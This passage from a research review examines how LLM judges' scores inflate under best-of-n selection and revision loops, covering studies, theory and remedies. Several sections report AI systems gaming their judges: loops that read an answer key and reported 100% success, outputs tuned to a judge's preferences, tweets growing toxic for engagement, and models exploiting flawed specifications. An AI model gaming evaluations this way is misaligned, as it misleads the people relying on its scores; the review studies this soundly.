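How large n can safely be depends on the scorer, because the scorer affects where quality peaks. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, which moves the peak to a larger n. More training data also helped, but below about 2,000 labeled pairs the proxies barely beat chance. The generator's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from selection because it started from better answers, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

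The rule for dividing a winner's lead between quality and error can't explain the fall, because under that rule a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues suspect that heavy selection picks answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may reward length far beyond the point where it helps.

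One of their example questions is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. From 100 to 1,000 answers, the winner was a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At 30,000, the winner was about a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results for individual questions are less regular than the average curve, and the gold model also makes mistakes. The experiment measures how far the proxies drift from another model, and people might have disagreed with both.

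### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers usually report a judge's average error. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that a low average error doesn't guarantee good results when best-of-n selects from many answers.

Suppose one answer in 100 is worthless but gets full marks on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge scores all other answers correctly. The mean squared error is 0.01, and its square root, a common measure of typical error, is only 0.1. But a set of 100 answers contains at least one of these overrated answers 63% of the time, and an overrated answer then wins unless a correctly scored answer also gets full marks.

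In general, an answer that turns up once in n samples can have an error $\sqrt{n}$ times the typical error without making the judge look any worse on average. Huang and colleagues turn this into a bound on the shortfall, the difference in quality between the selected answers and those of an ideal comparison method. Leaving out constants, and with scores between 0 and 1, it is

$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim \frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon.$$

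Here $\varepsilon$ is the judge's typical error, and $C$ measures how rarely the generator writes good answers. If good answers make up a twentieth of its output, $C$ is 20. As n grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, while the second term grows because the sample is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one.

The best n balances the two, but even then the shortfall of best-of-n can be proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the typical error. The best possible method has a shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the two shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

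The researchers prove these worst-case results by constructing problems where the judge's errors fall where they do the most harm. They also prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n does about as well as any method can, provided that none of the answers the ideal method would give is extremely rare for the generator. In their tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy first rose with n and then fell for several generators.

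### Correct answers against incorrect ones

When each answer is either right or wrong, best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer scores above the highest-scoring incorrect one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analyze how this comparison changes as n grows in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*.

Suppose the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and the scores of wrong answers are normally distributed with mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. The highest of $m$ draws from either distribution is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. For small samples the means matter most, so a judge that scores correct answers higher on average will help select them. As the sample grows, the $\sigma$ term matters more, and the highest score eventually comes from the group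 whose scores vary more.

Accuracy therefore rises and then falls if correct answers have the higher average but wrong answers have the wider spread. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at about

$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

This estimate is very sensitive to the spreads. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The turnover comes at about 7 answers if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, but at about 3,000 if it is 1.25. The formula also only approximates the crossover, so it is more useful for explaining a decline than for choosing n in advance.

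Conversely, if wrong answers score higher on average but correct answers' scores vary more, accuracy falls at first and then recovers when n is large.

To test these ideas, Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs in math, formal proofs and programming. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and this combination makes accuracy rise and then fall as n grows. In the results they show, accuracy usually rose more slowly than with a perfect selector, and in some cases it leveled off or declined.

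Scores from prompted judges on a 10-point scale don't have such long tails, because many answers tie at the top. In the extreme case, a judge that only accepts or rejects, all accepted answers tie. For these judges, the inflation depends on how many of the top-scoring answers are correct.

### Sixteen programs per problem

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this kind of judge on code, without training anything. Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, wrote 16 programs for each of the 120 most recent suitable problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, for a total of 1,920 programs. The same model judged each program, accepting or rejecting it after reading the problem and the program, but without seeing a reference solution or the tests. Zhou then ran every program against unit tests to check whether it worked.

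For each n from 1 to 16, Zhou selected at random among the programs the judge had accepted. Zhou averaged over all possible subsets of the 16 programs, so the results don't depend on which programs came first. Here the judge–truth gap is the share of selected programs that the judge accepted minus the share that passed the unit tests.

The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the unit-test pass rate was 0.20 with one program per problem and 0.588 (95% confidence interval 0.506 to 0.669) with the best of 16. The pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%, so the judge's acceptance rate for the selected programs rose from about 47% to about 88%. When Zhou generated new sets of programs, the gap was again large, at about 0.55.

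Part of this growth occurs simply because a lenient judge given 16 programs almost always accepts at least one. A graded score instead of a yes or no might have worked better, but only if working programs generally scored higher than broken ones.

The success rate may have stayed flat because the judge cannot tell good programs from bad ones within a problem, or because, for most problems, the 16 programs either all worked or all failed, in which case no judge could have helped. The growing gap matters either way, because anyone who relied on the judge would have concluded that the programs had improved greatly.

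The same 1,920 programs looked very different to other judges. Zhou gave some of them a strict instruction and a more lenient one.

| Judge | Gap with 16 programs, strict | Gap with 16 programs, lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | – |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.522 | 0.637 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.106 | 0.722 |
| Ministral-3-8B | −0.094 | 0.155 |

A negative gap means the judge accepted fewer of the selected programs than worked. Changing the instruction alone moved Llama-3.1-8B from rejecting too many programs to accepting far too many. The size of the gap therefore reflects how a developer words the judge's prompt as much as how strongly best-of-n selects.

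Zhou repeated the experiment on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a high-school math competition. Ministral-3-8B wrote 16 answers to each problem and judged them itself. With all 16 answers and a strict prompt, the gap reached 0.348.

This replication is weaker evidence because a length limit cut off 21% of the answers and 31.9% had no readable final answer. For single answers, Zhou found a gap of 0.143 among the 300 that were complete and readable, and 0.090 when every incomplete or unreadable answer counted as rejected. These checks show that the judge overrated its own answers before any selection, but they don't directly test how much selection added.

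All of these models are small, which limits how far the numbers carry over to current systems. The gap can't be larger than the share of selected answers that are wrong. In the coding experiment, 71% of the selected programs failed, so the gap could have been as large as 0.71. If a generator solves 95% of its problems, the gap can be at most 0.05. Selection can therefore inflate the score most on tasks that are hard for the generator, and people often sample many answers for such tasks.

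### When more samples keep helping

Drawing more samples doesn't always lower true quality. In the model with normally distributed quality and error, true quality rises with every increase in n, although the score rises more. Yano and colleagues show that true quality need not fall with heavy tails either, provided the correct answers have the heavier tail.

Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, find both outcomes in one mathematical model. Their generator makes numerical predictions that scatter around its best guess, and the judge scores each prediction by its distance from the judge's estimate of the right answer. If that estimate is close enough to the truth, the average error falls steadily as the number of samples grows. With a perfect judge and many samples, doubling the number of samples cuts the error to about a quarter. If the estimate is far from the truth,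 the error falls until the number of samples reaches an optimum, then rises.

Halder and Pehlevan also had two small generators, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, solve grade-school math problems. As judges, they used a general 7-billion-parameter model and one specialized in math. In some cases there was a best number of samples, as their theory predicts. With a nearly ideal judge, the error fell steadily, much as it does in their theoretical model. Their theory implies that extra samples help less on harder tasks.

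Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the true quality of the selected answers changes direction at most once as n grows, which would make the best n easy to find. They call this the "inevitability of reward hacking", but the theorem also allows quality to keep rising however large n gets.

As stated, the theorem is too general. Suppose the only good answers are those the judge ranks between the 50th and 97th percentiles and those in the top 0.05%. The chance that the winner is good is then 47% with one answer, 74% with 10, 10% with 200 and almost 100% with 20,000. The theorem holds if average quality changes direction at most once as the judge score rises. That is plausible for many judges, but a developer who sees quality fall between two values of n can't be certain that it will keep falling.

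### Softer selection

Improving the judge can reduce the damage. Zhou narrowed the gap for a larger judge by making it write its own solution first. Other remedies change only how the program uses the judge's scores.

The simplest is soft best-of-n, which usually returns a high-scoring answer but not always the highest. It picks answer $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_j}}.$$

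When $\lambda$ is zero the choice is random, and when $\lambda$ is very large it is ordinary best-of-n. If three answers score 9, 8 and 7 and $\lambda$ is 1, the program returns them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. This reduces the advantage of both overrated and excellent answers. Halder and Pehlevan found that there is a best $\lambda$ for a given number of samples, and that it is higher when the judge is better.

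Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers each time and returns the highest-scoring one. It has a single setting to adjust and, if scores are evenly distributed, comes within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible KL divergence for a given average score. In their experiments, however, true quality still rose and then fell, much as it did under ordinary best-of-n.

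Either rule therefore needs a good setting. HedgeTune, the researchers' method for finding one, takes a set of answers with both judge scores and true scores and calculates where stronger selection stops improving true quality. In a controlled test, they took 60,000 answers to one prompt from Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, and deliberately corrupted the scores for the top 5%. With about 50 or more answers, soft selection at the best setting gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n. In a second test, with trained reward models, some scorers were so bad that the best setting was no selection.

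Huang and colleagues go further with a method they call inference-time pessimism. It works in two stages:

1. The program samples n answers and calculates a cutoff from their scores. Answers below the cutoff get no weight, and above it the weight rises in proportion to the score.
2. It then samples new answers one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none of them, it returns one more fresh answer.

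A setting $\beta$ controls how cautious the method is. With four answers scored 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 and a $\beta$ of 0.2, the cutoff is 0.33. If the generator were equally likely to write each of the four, the method would return them about 71%, 21%, 8% and 0% of the time.

The pessimistic rule's advantage appears with large samples. Best-of-n can make a rare answer up to n times as common. For scores between 0 and 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.2, the pessimistic rule can make it at most about six times as common, however many answers the program samples. If one answer in 1,000 is a disastrous mistake that the judge scores above all others, best-of-1,000 returns such a mistake 63% of the time, and the pessimistic rule does so less than 1% of the time.

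Huang and colleagues prove that with the right $\beta$, their method achieves the best possible shortfall, up to a constant factor. The right $\beta$ depends on the judge's error and on how often the generator writes good answers, and users seldom know either. They also prove that for any fixed $\beta$, more sampling can't lower quality below a certain level. On GSM8K, the method's accuracy held up as n grew, while ordinary best-of-n became less accurate.

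Yano and colleagues try to do without true scores. After at least 32 answers, their program fits two overlapping bell curves to the judge's scores and assumes that the curve with the higher average represents the correct answers. If the curve with the lower average is wider and n has passed the estimated turnover, the program stops sampling. With a reward model that was especially prone to overrating wrong answers, this improved accuracy and saved computation where best-of-n would have declined. It did not improve accuracy where more samples kept helping. The method also relies on the judge scoring correct answers higher on average, which is part of what a user would want to check.

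HedgeTune checks the judge directly, but it needs true scores to do so. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a more powerful reward model or another AI judge. The calibration would then find the amount of selection that maximizes the second judge's scores, which may reflect mistakes it shares with the first. Unit tests, answer keys or human ratings on a few hundred answers would be a better source. A sample is enough because the calibration is needed only once for each combination of generator, judge and task.

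## Does revising on a judge's feedback raise the score more than the quality?

Revising on a judge's feedback often raises the score more than the quality, and sometimes lowers the quality. In a revision loop, unlike in best-of-n selection, the judge's comments change the next draft, and then the same judge scores it. The score may rise because the draft is better, or because it suits the judge's tastes or visibly follows the judge's advice.

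### College essays over five rounds

Jane Pan and colleagues ran the founding experiment on 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a language model acted as the judge and another copy as the author. In each round, the judge scored the current essay from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, gave an overall score, and wrote suggestions. The author then rewrote the essay using the scores and suggestions. After five rounds, each essay had six versions, including the original.

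The researchers ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 as both author and judge, and again with GPT-4. They also varied how much of the earlier dialogue each role could see, independently showing each one either the last round or the last three. This gave four combinations and 92 series of essays per model.

To measure true quality, they hired 23 native English speakers with a background in the humanities. Three of them scored each essay, using the same rubric as the judge. No rater scored two versions from the same series, so none could reward an essay for improving on an earlier version.

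With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge's scores then climbed well above the human ones. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Conventions was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept rising. On the others, the human scores leveled off after one revision or fell in the last few rounds.

The effect was weaker with GPT-4. Its scores were also higher than the human scores in the middle rounds, but the human scores rose toward the end. GPT-4's revisions therefore seem to have improved the essays, though by less than its scores suggested.

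In one of the published series, small changes to an essay about leading a school choral speaking team raised the judge's scores. GPT-3.5 gave the essay 5 for details, with feedback that it lacked vivid sensory description. The revision was mostly a paraphrase, yet the score for details rose to 8, with praise for the vivid sensory descriptions. The feedback also included a question about how the experience had shaped the student's leadership. The author changed some words in the opening paragraph and added two general sentences about leadership at the end, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9.

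In the next round the author returned the essay unchanged, and the judge lowered the score for details from 9 to 7. GPT-3.5's scores were evidently noisy as well as generous, so the averages are better evidence than any one series.

### How much of the inflation came from memory?

Jane Pan and colleagues also scored the essays with an "offline judge," which used the same model and rubric as the judge in the loop but read one essay at a time without the dialogue. The author never received its scores. In the GPT-3.5 runs, the offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores.

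The offline judge, also GPT-3.5, mostly did not overrate the essays after five rounds of revision, as it should have if the essays themselves were causing the inflated scores. Much of the inflation therefore seems to have come from what the judge in the loop retained in its context, and less from the essays.

The researchers instead emphasize that the author and the judge are the same model, so they probably share weaknesses, and the author's edits may drift toward text that both overrate. The researchers suspect that a growing shared dialogue makes this worse, because both roles settle on the same misreading of the rubric. The offline result is consistent with a misreading that exists only within the dialogue, but it counts against the stronger idea that the final essays exploit a general weakness of GPT-3.5.

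The judge's memory alone doesn't explain the inflated scores either, since a judge that saw three earlier rounds inflated its scores only if the author also saw three. The gap between judge and human scores was clear when both roles saw one earlier round and larger when both saw three. It was no longer statistically significant when one role saw more than the other. The researchers conclude that sharing the same context matters more than its length. That conclusion is tentative, because each combination had only 23 series, and a gap that misses statistical significance in one setting isn't necessarily smaller than a gap that reaches it in another.

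A larger experiment tested how a judge's scores change when its prompt mentions an earlier attempt and that attempt's score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the passing mark. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision, numbered the attempt and gave a random earlier score that was always below 4. The texts never changed, so an independent judge should have given the same scores with or without this information.

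Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points, and Llama-3.1-8B's hardly changed. The judges' scores for code reviews changed much less than those for summaries, stories and factual answers. Scores were generally higher when the prompt only called the text a revision. But the full version added both the attempt number and the earlier score, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of the earlier score alone. In a follow-up test on one model and task, neither warning the judge to disregard the added details nor asking it to reason first reduced the effect.

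The researchers found a similar effect on company data with human labels. When the prompt contained a wrong earlier label, judges switched to it in about 10% of the cases they otherwise classified correctly.

These results cover only low earlier scores, so they don't show that high ones inflate the next score. In the essay loop, the early scores were lower than the later ones, so this kind of anchoring should have pulled the later ones down. The inflation there more likely came from something else in the dialogue, such as the judge seeing drafts adopt its own suggestions. This explanation is a guess, because neither the essay experiment nor the anchoring experiment separates remembered suggestions from remembered scores. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a related "refinement-aware" bias, in which a judge scores an answer differently when it knows the answer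 has been refined.

Reviewing in a fresh session doesn't necessarily make a model much better at finding errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors the model found with the share of its complaints that were right. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% and single reviews with the full history in view scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the same session, with the first still in view, did clearly worse, at 21.7%, partly because fewer of its complaints were right.

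That last condition resembles a revision loop, in which the judge reviews repeatedly with access to its earlier comments. But the study is small and involved no revision, and Song excluded one set of reviews because the records didn't allow verification.

A judge without memory can't credit a draft for following earlier advice or be influenced by earlier scores. In the GPT-3.5 runs, the offline judge's scores would have given a user a much more accurate picture of the essays. But the offline judge never guided the author's revisions. A judge that forgets each round but still writes the feedback would push the drafts toward its own preferences, and the author could still remember what the judge had asked for. Removing the judge's memory also doesn't remove a preference for length or a cheerful tone, which affects even its first reading.

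### Translations that seem to get better

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, found strong inflation in a loop with very little memory. They study what they call self-bias, the amount by which a model overrates its own output:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_i\right)$$

Here $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the model's expected score for its own output on task $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the output's true quality. The formula gives the average gap between the two over $n$ tasks when the model judges itself.

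The main task was to translate Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. The model listed the errors in its translation, and each minor error lowered the score by 1 point and each major error by 5, down to a minimum of −25. The model then rewrote the translation. At each step it saw only the most recent translation or feedback. The program kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version.

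For Yoruba, a graduate student scored 50 translations from each of three models before the first revision and after the tenth.

| Model | Own score, start | Own score, end | Human score, start | Human score, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −6.92 | −0.52 | −15.0 | −15.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | −2.61 | −0.03 | −22.2 | −21.9 |
| Gemini | −8.92 | −0.72 | −17.3 | −18.3 |

By the end of the revision loop, all three models rated their translations as nearly perfect, while the human scores had barely changed or had fallen. GPT-3.5 rated its translations 19.6 points above the human scores before it revised anything, and revision widened that gap by only 2.3 points. For GPT-4, revision widened the gap by about 6.5 points. The human scores are thin evidence because they come from one rater and 50 sentences, but self-bias also grew across the four languages in an automatic comparison with reference translations.

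One example sentence is about four-month-old mice that are no longer diabetic. GPT-4's first translation described four rats "without diabetes that have developed diabetes". GPT-4 and the human rater both gave it −11. Two revisions later, the translation described "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes", which still had the wrong animal, the wrong number and the contradiction. GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0, but the human rater still gave it −11.

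These models had no long dialogue to remember, so a judge with little memory can still produce inflated scores. The rule for keeping revisions probably contributed. If a program keeps only the revisions that score higher, the recorded score can only go up, and accidental overratings accumulate. Over ten rounds, this produces the same winner's curse as best-of-n selection.

A preference for familiar style may also have contributed. Xu and colleagues had the three models paraphrase translations from a separate system, without asking them to improve the translations. The paraphrases scored worse on the automatic comparison, but the models treated them as better.

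The loop also produced real gains. An automatic measure of fluency and clarity rose for all three models. In another task, the models had to write a text using about 30 given words. The share of GPT-3.5's texts that included all of them rose from about 2% to 20% by around the fifth round, although its own estimate of that share rose faster.

Accurate feedback also made the translations better. The researchers replaced the model's own criticism with feedback from a separate system that could see a reference translation. This system told the model the location, type and severity of each error, but never the correct wording. Quality then rose round after round. In the mouse example, GPT-4's translation became almost correct, with the human score going from −11 to −2 to −1.

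### When the score is right but the goal is incomplete

Optimizing for a judge's score can also do harm when the score is accurate. *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, published the same year by Alexander Pan (not the Pan of the essay experiment), Jones and colleagues, studied a loop that rewrote tweets to get more engagement from simulated readers. The tweets became more toxic as the loop optimized them for engagement.

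Alexander Pan and colleagues distinguish two ways in which feedback can cause such side effects. In output refinement, the model uses the feedback to rework a particular output, as with the tweets. In policy refinement, it changes how it acts in general. In both cases, the side effects grew with more rounds of feedback. They argue that better prompts don't reliably prevent the problem, because people may forget to state a constraint and models may not follow it. They also found that larger models didn't solve it.

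The three studies from 2024 define failure differently. Jane Pan and colleagues compare a judge with human raters who use the same rubric, so failure means the judge applies the rubric wrongly. Xu and colleagues measure how much a model overrates its own work, which it may do before any revision, and then test whether the revision loop increases the overrating. Alexander Pan and colleagues define failure as damage to something the score doesn't measure, even though the tweets may really be more engaging.

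The difference affects what a developer should do. A more accurate engagement judge would only produce more engaging tweets, toxic or not, so the developer has to make low toxicity part of the goal. The invented dust figure in the vacuum summary could be either kind of failure. The judge applied the rubric badly if accuracy was one of the criteria, but may have applied it correctly if the only criterion was persuasiveness.

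### When the judge lacks the requirements

A judge can also do harm just by lacking information it needs. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what a judge saw and measured what happened when a generator acted on its reports.

Their main test used IFEval, a set of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as length, format or particular keywords. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B wrote 1,080 responses, which had to meet 1,664 requirements in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each response and reported its defects, and the model that wrote the response revised it once. A program then checked the result, so the measurement did not depend on a judge's opinion.

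The researchers compared two versions of this judge, one that saw the instruction and the response, and one that saw only the response and so didn't know the requirements. They also tried two kinds of feedback that didn't come from a judge: a bare request to revise, and a list of the requirements the response had actually failed.

They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answering 300 factual questions and 300 grade-school arithmetic problems. For the factual questions, the uninformed judge saw the question and answer but not the source material. For arithmetic, it saw the worked solution but not the problem. The accurate report for both tasks stated only that an answer was wrong.

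| Feedback | Requirements met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic solved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Uninformed judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Accurate defect report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, feedback from the uninformed judge was much worse than no feedback. With only an instruction to revise, the generators fixed 98 failed requirements and broke 56 they had already met. With the uninformed judge's reports, they fixed 90 and broke 331. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of those 331 as failed, and the other 146 were side effects of edits aimed at something else.

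The responses got worse with each round of revision. On a subset of 300, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three.

Many developers hide part of the task from the judge, though few would hide all of it. For example, a company's formatting rules may be in a system prompt that the judge doesn't receive. Kumar and colleagues imitated this by removing all the checkable requirements from the user's request before giving it to the judge. Revising on this judge's feedback lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points, whereas a bare instruction to revise raised it by 5.9 points on the same responses.

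Revision raised the share of requirements met by 4.2 points when the judge saw about 63% of them, almost as much as the 4.8 points when it saw them all. With an uninformed judge, revision caused a loss of 10.1 points, which shrank to 3.8 when the generator acted only on the judge's most serious complaint.

Giving the judge full information helped only when the judge could apply it. On IFEval, Gemini's reports with full information did about as well after one round as no report. Its gain of about one point on the factual questions was within the noise, and its arithmetic result was slightly below the starting point. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the informed judge, all three tasks improved, by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points. Without the information, Haiku's reports lowered scores on IFEval and the factual questions, and probably on arithmetic.

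The arithmetic column shows why a comparison with a bare instruction to revise is necessary. That instruction alone made Llama turn 69 of its 265 correct solutions into wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check a formatting rule by rereading the instruction but has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation, so pressure to change something leads it to change a right answer. On the factual questions, the bare instruction did almost as much damage as the uninformed judge, so most of that loss may have come from revision itself.

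The form of the feedback also mattered. On the IFEval subset, giving only an informed judge's score from 1 to 5 led to a gain of 3.6 points, less than the 5.9 points from a plain instruction to revise. Written comments also led to a gain of 5.9 points, a list of the requirements the judge believed had failed led to 1.3, and the list of actual failures led to 7.4.

The researchers think feedback helps to the extent that its complaints are correct, and that finding more defects matters less. This is plausible, but it wasn't their original prediction. They derived many predictions from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and wrote down 83 claims before the runs. They tested 81, and only 32 met the standard they had set. Nearly all their attempts to predict individual results from measures of information failed.

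One failed claim was a ranking of the five kinds of feedback on IFEval. The researchers noticed the link with accurate complaints only after that failure. They then predicted it for the other two tasks, where it held, but each test ranked only three kinds of feedback, which would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, and the accurate report was bound to do well. They had also predicted that on factual questions the uninformed judge would do at least 5 points worse than a plain instruction to revise, but the difference was less than 1 point. They correctly predicted the harm on IFEval, which recurred with the second judge.

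### Bad advice and exploited preferences

The IFEval result shows that a judge can make good answers worse by giving bad advice that the generators follow, but it isn't evidence of reward hacking. Kumar and colleagues don't report the judge's scores from round to round, so the uninformed judge may not have scored the later drafts any higher.

Wahi's document-checking system is a clearer case of exploiting a judge's preference. The search that adopted the judge's vocabulary did it by starting every stated reason with the same rigid preamble. The preamble added no information, but the judge gave higher scores for the terms in it. Some of Wahi's other loops skipped the task and read the answer key. Across six test suites, those runs all reported 100% success, while runs that did not read the key reported between 35.3% and 88.9%.

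The two problems need different remedies. If a judge gives bad advice because it can't see the requirements, the developer can supply them. That wouldn't have helped with the college essays, where GPT-3.5 had the full essay and rubric and still overrated the revisions. When revisions exploit a judge's preference, the developer needs to check their quality in a way that doesn't depend on that preference.

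Many loops probably have both problems. In the vacuum example, the judge's question about cleaning is bad advice because the generator has no figure to give. The invented figure then scores higher because it exploits the judge's preference for confident detail.

Models can exploit a flaw in the written criteria even if the judge applies them perfectly. In *Specification Self-Correction* (2025), models exploited flawed instructions in 50% to 70% of cases on creative writing and coding tasks. Having the model criticize its own answer and then rewrite the instructions typically reduced the flaws by more than 90%.

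### Results with newer models

More recent studies mostly use different designs from the essay experiment, and their results are mixed. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) counted feedback as useful only if the revised answer beat both the generator's ordinary first answer and the judge's top choice from an equal number of unrevised answers. If a run revised four answers twice each, for example, the second comparison was with the judge's top choice from 12 unrevised answers. No judge's comments led to useful revisions across the different kinds of task. The judges sometimes praised flawed answers for their style and criticized correct ones for minor points of style.

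Comparing revision with best-of-n selection, using the same amount of computation for each, is a stricter test than most revision loops are given. A loop can improve on the first draft and still fail, because selection might have produced a better answer. Such a failure doesn't show that feedback never works, since the results could differ for a judge that runs tests or reads the source material.

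With later models, rising scores still diverge from other measures. In *LLM Review* (2026), where writing models revise stories using feedback from one another, GPT-4o's stories got the highest scores from an AI judge but were less original by rule-based measures. The researchers suspect that the judge favored its own model family. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), which did not involve a feedback loop, AI reviewers gave some of GPT-6 Astra's rewrites higher scores for clarity, but human readers found them harder to read.

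Even training a generator on a judge's verdicts doesn't always inflate the score. Zhou trained Gemma-3-12B on grade-school math with its own verdicts as the reward. In three of five runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 24%. In the other two runs, acceptance fell. Results from a revision loop may vary as much between runs, which is a reason to repeat an experiment before concluding that a judge is safe or unsafe.

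It is also unclear whether stronger models reduce the problem. GPT-4's scores diverged less from human ratings than GPT-3.5's, and Xu and colleagues found that self-bias leveled off in the largest of three Llama 2 models but kept growing in the two smaller ones. However, *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) found that more capable models learned to game tasks more often when they could see their rewards and try again. Those tasks gave a high reward only for gaming, whereas a model can also raise an essay's score by writing a better essay.

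## How many rounds of revision are worth running?

In most published experiments, most of the gain comes from the first two or three rounds of revision. A few more can be worthwhile if the model receives test results or other outside information. On questions with a short correct answer, a model that only rereads its own work often gains nothing, even in the first round.

### From Self-Refine to reasoning models

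Self-Refine argued for revision loops in 2023. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, put its gains at 5 to 40 percentage points, depending on the task. Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues responded to Self-Refine later in 2023 with *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They found that on reasoning tests such as GSM8K, self-correction without good external feedback often brought no consistent improvement and sometimes made answers worse.

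These results are compatible because rereading helps more with visible faults, such as a review that still sounds negative, than with mistakes in a calculation. Kumar and colleagues' experiment showed the same pattern.

Newer models often check their reasoning before they answer, but many still struggle to find faults in a finished answer. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 hard problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities, with up to five turns per problem. GPT-4.1 checked every answer against a list of about ten requirements. When the models had to find their own faults, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.3%, a gain of only 1.8 points over the five turns, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points.

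The models did far better when the prompt listed the requirements that the last answer had failed. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points this way and reached 98.4%. An ordinary judge's feedback would probably help less, because this feedback came from the same list that GPT-4.1 used for grading. But the result shows that strong models can fix most faults when told what they are.

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), Tao, Friedland and colleagues tested whether seeing its own draft helps a model. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, answered questions and then reconsidered their answers. They also answered the same questions again without seeing their drafts. On a multiple-choice math test, reconsidering was no better than starting afresh for four of the models and slightly worse for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the models guessed a film's rating from a review, reconsidering raised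 every model's squared error by 5% to 29%. People who did the same tasks improved on their second attempt.

Further rounds didn't help either. In a test of up to five rounds with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, almost all of the change came in the first. GPT-5.2, a newer model, scored about one point lower on the math test after one round of revision.

Tao and colleagues argue that a model can't reduce its uncertainty about the answer if it sees nothing new. This is too strong as a general rule, because a math problem already determines its answer, and more work may find it without new information. The argument fits their own tasks better, since each draft was one choice with a sentence or two of explanation. The model was also asked to agree or disagree with the draft, which may have encouraged needless changes. When it was told to make a change only if it found a specific error, the film ratings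 still got worse, but by less.

Telling each model only whether its math answer was right or wrong made accuracy 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than when it reconsidered without help. Much of the benefit came from models not changing correct answers.

### Results by round

Longer answers leave more to improve. In *GIER* (Dewri, 2025), GPT-4.1 scored its own answers against written criteria, explained the scores and revised the answers, for five rounds. One task was to find the evidence in a scientific abstract for or against a claim, and another was to pick out the sentences of a privacy policy that answer a question. Each task had 100 examples.

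In *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), three small reasoning models refined their reasoning up to three times before giving a final answer. In *Write, Execute, Refine* (2026), a model trained for the task revised instructions that GPT-5.1 had written for a tool-using agent. The table gives results from all three studies, in percent.

| Measure | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
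|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
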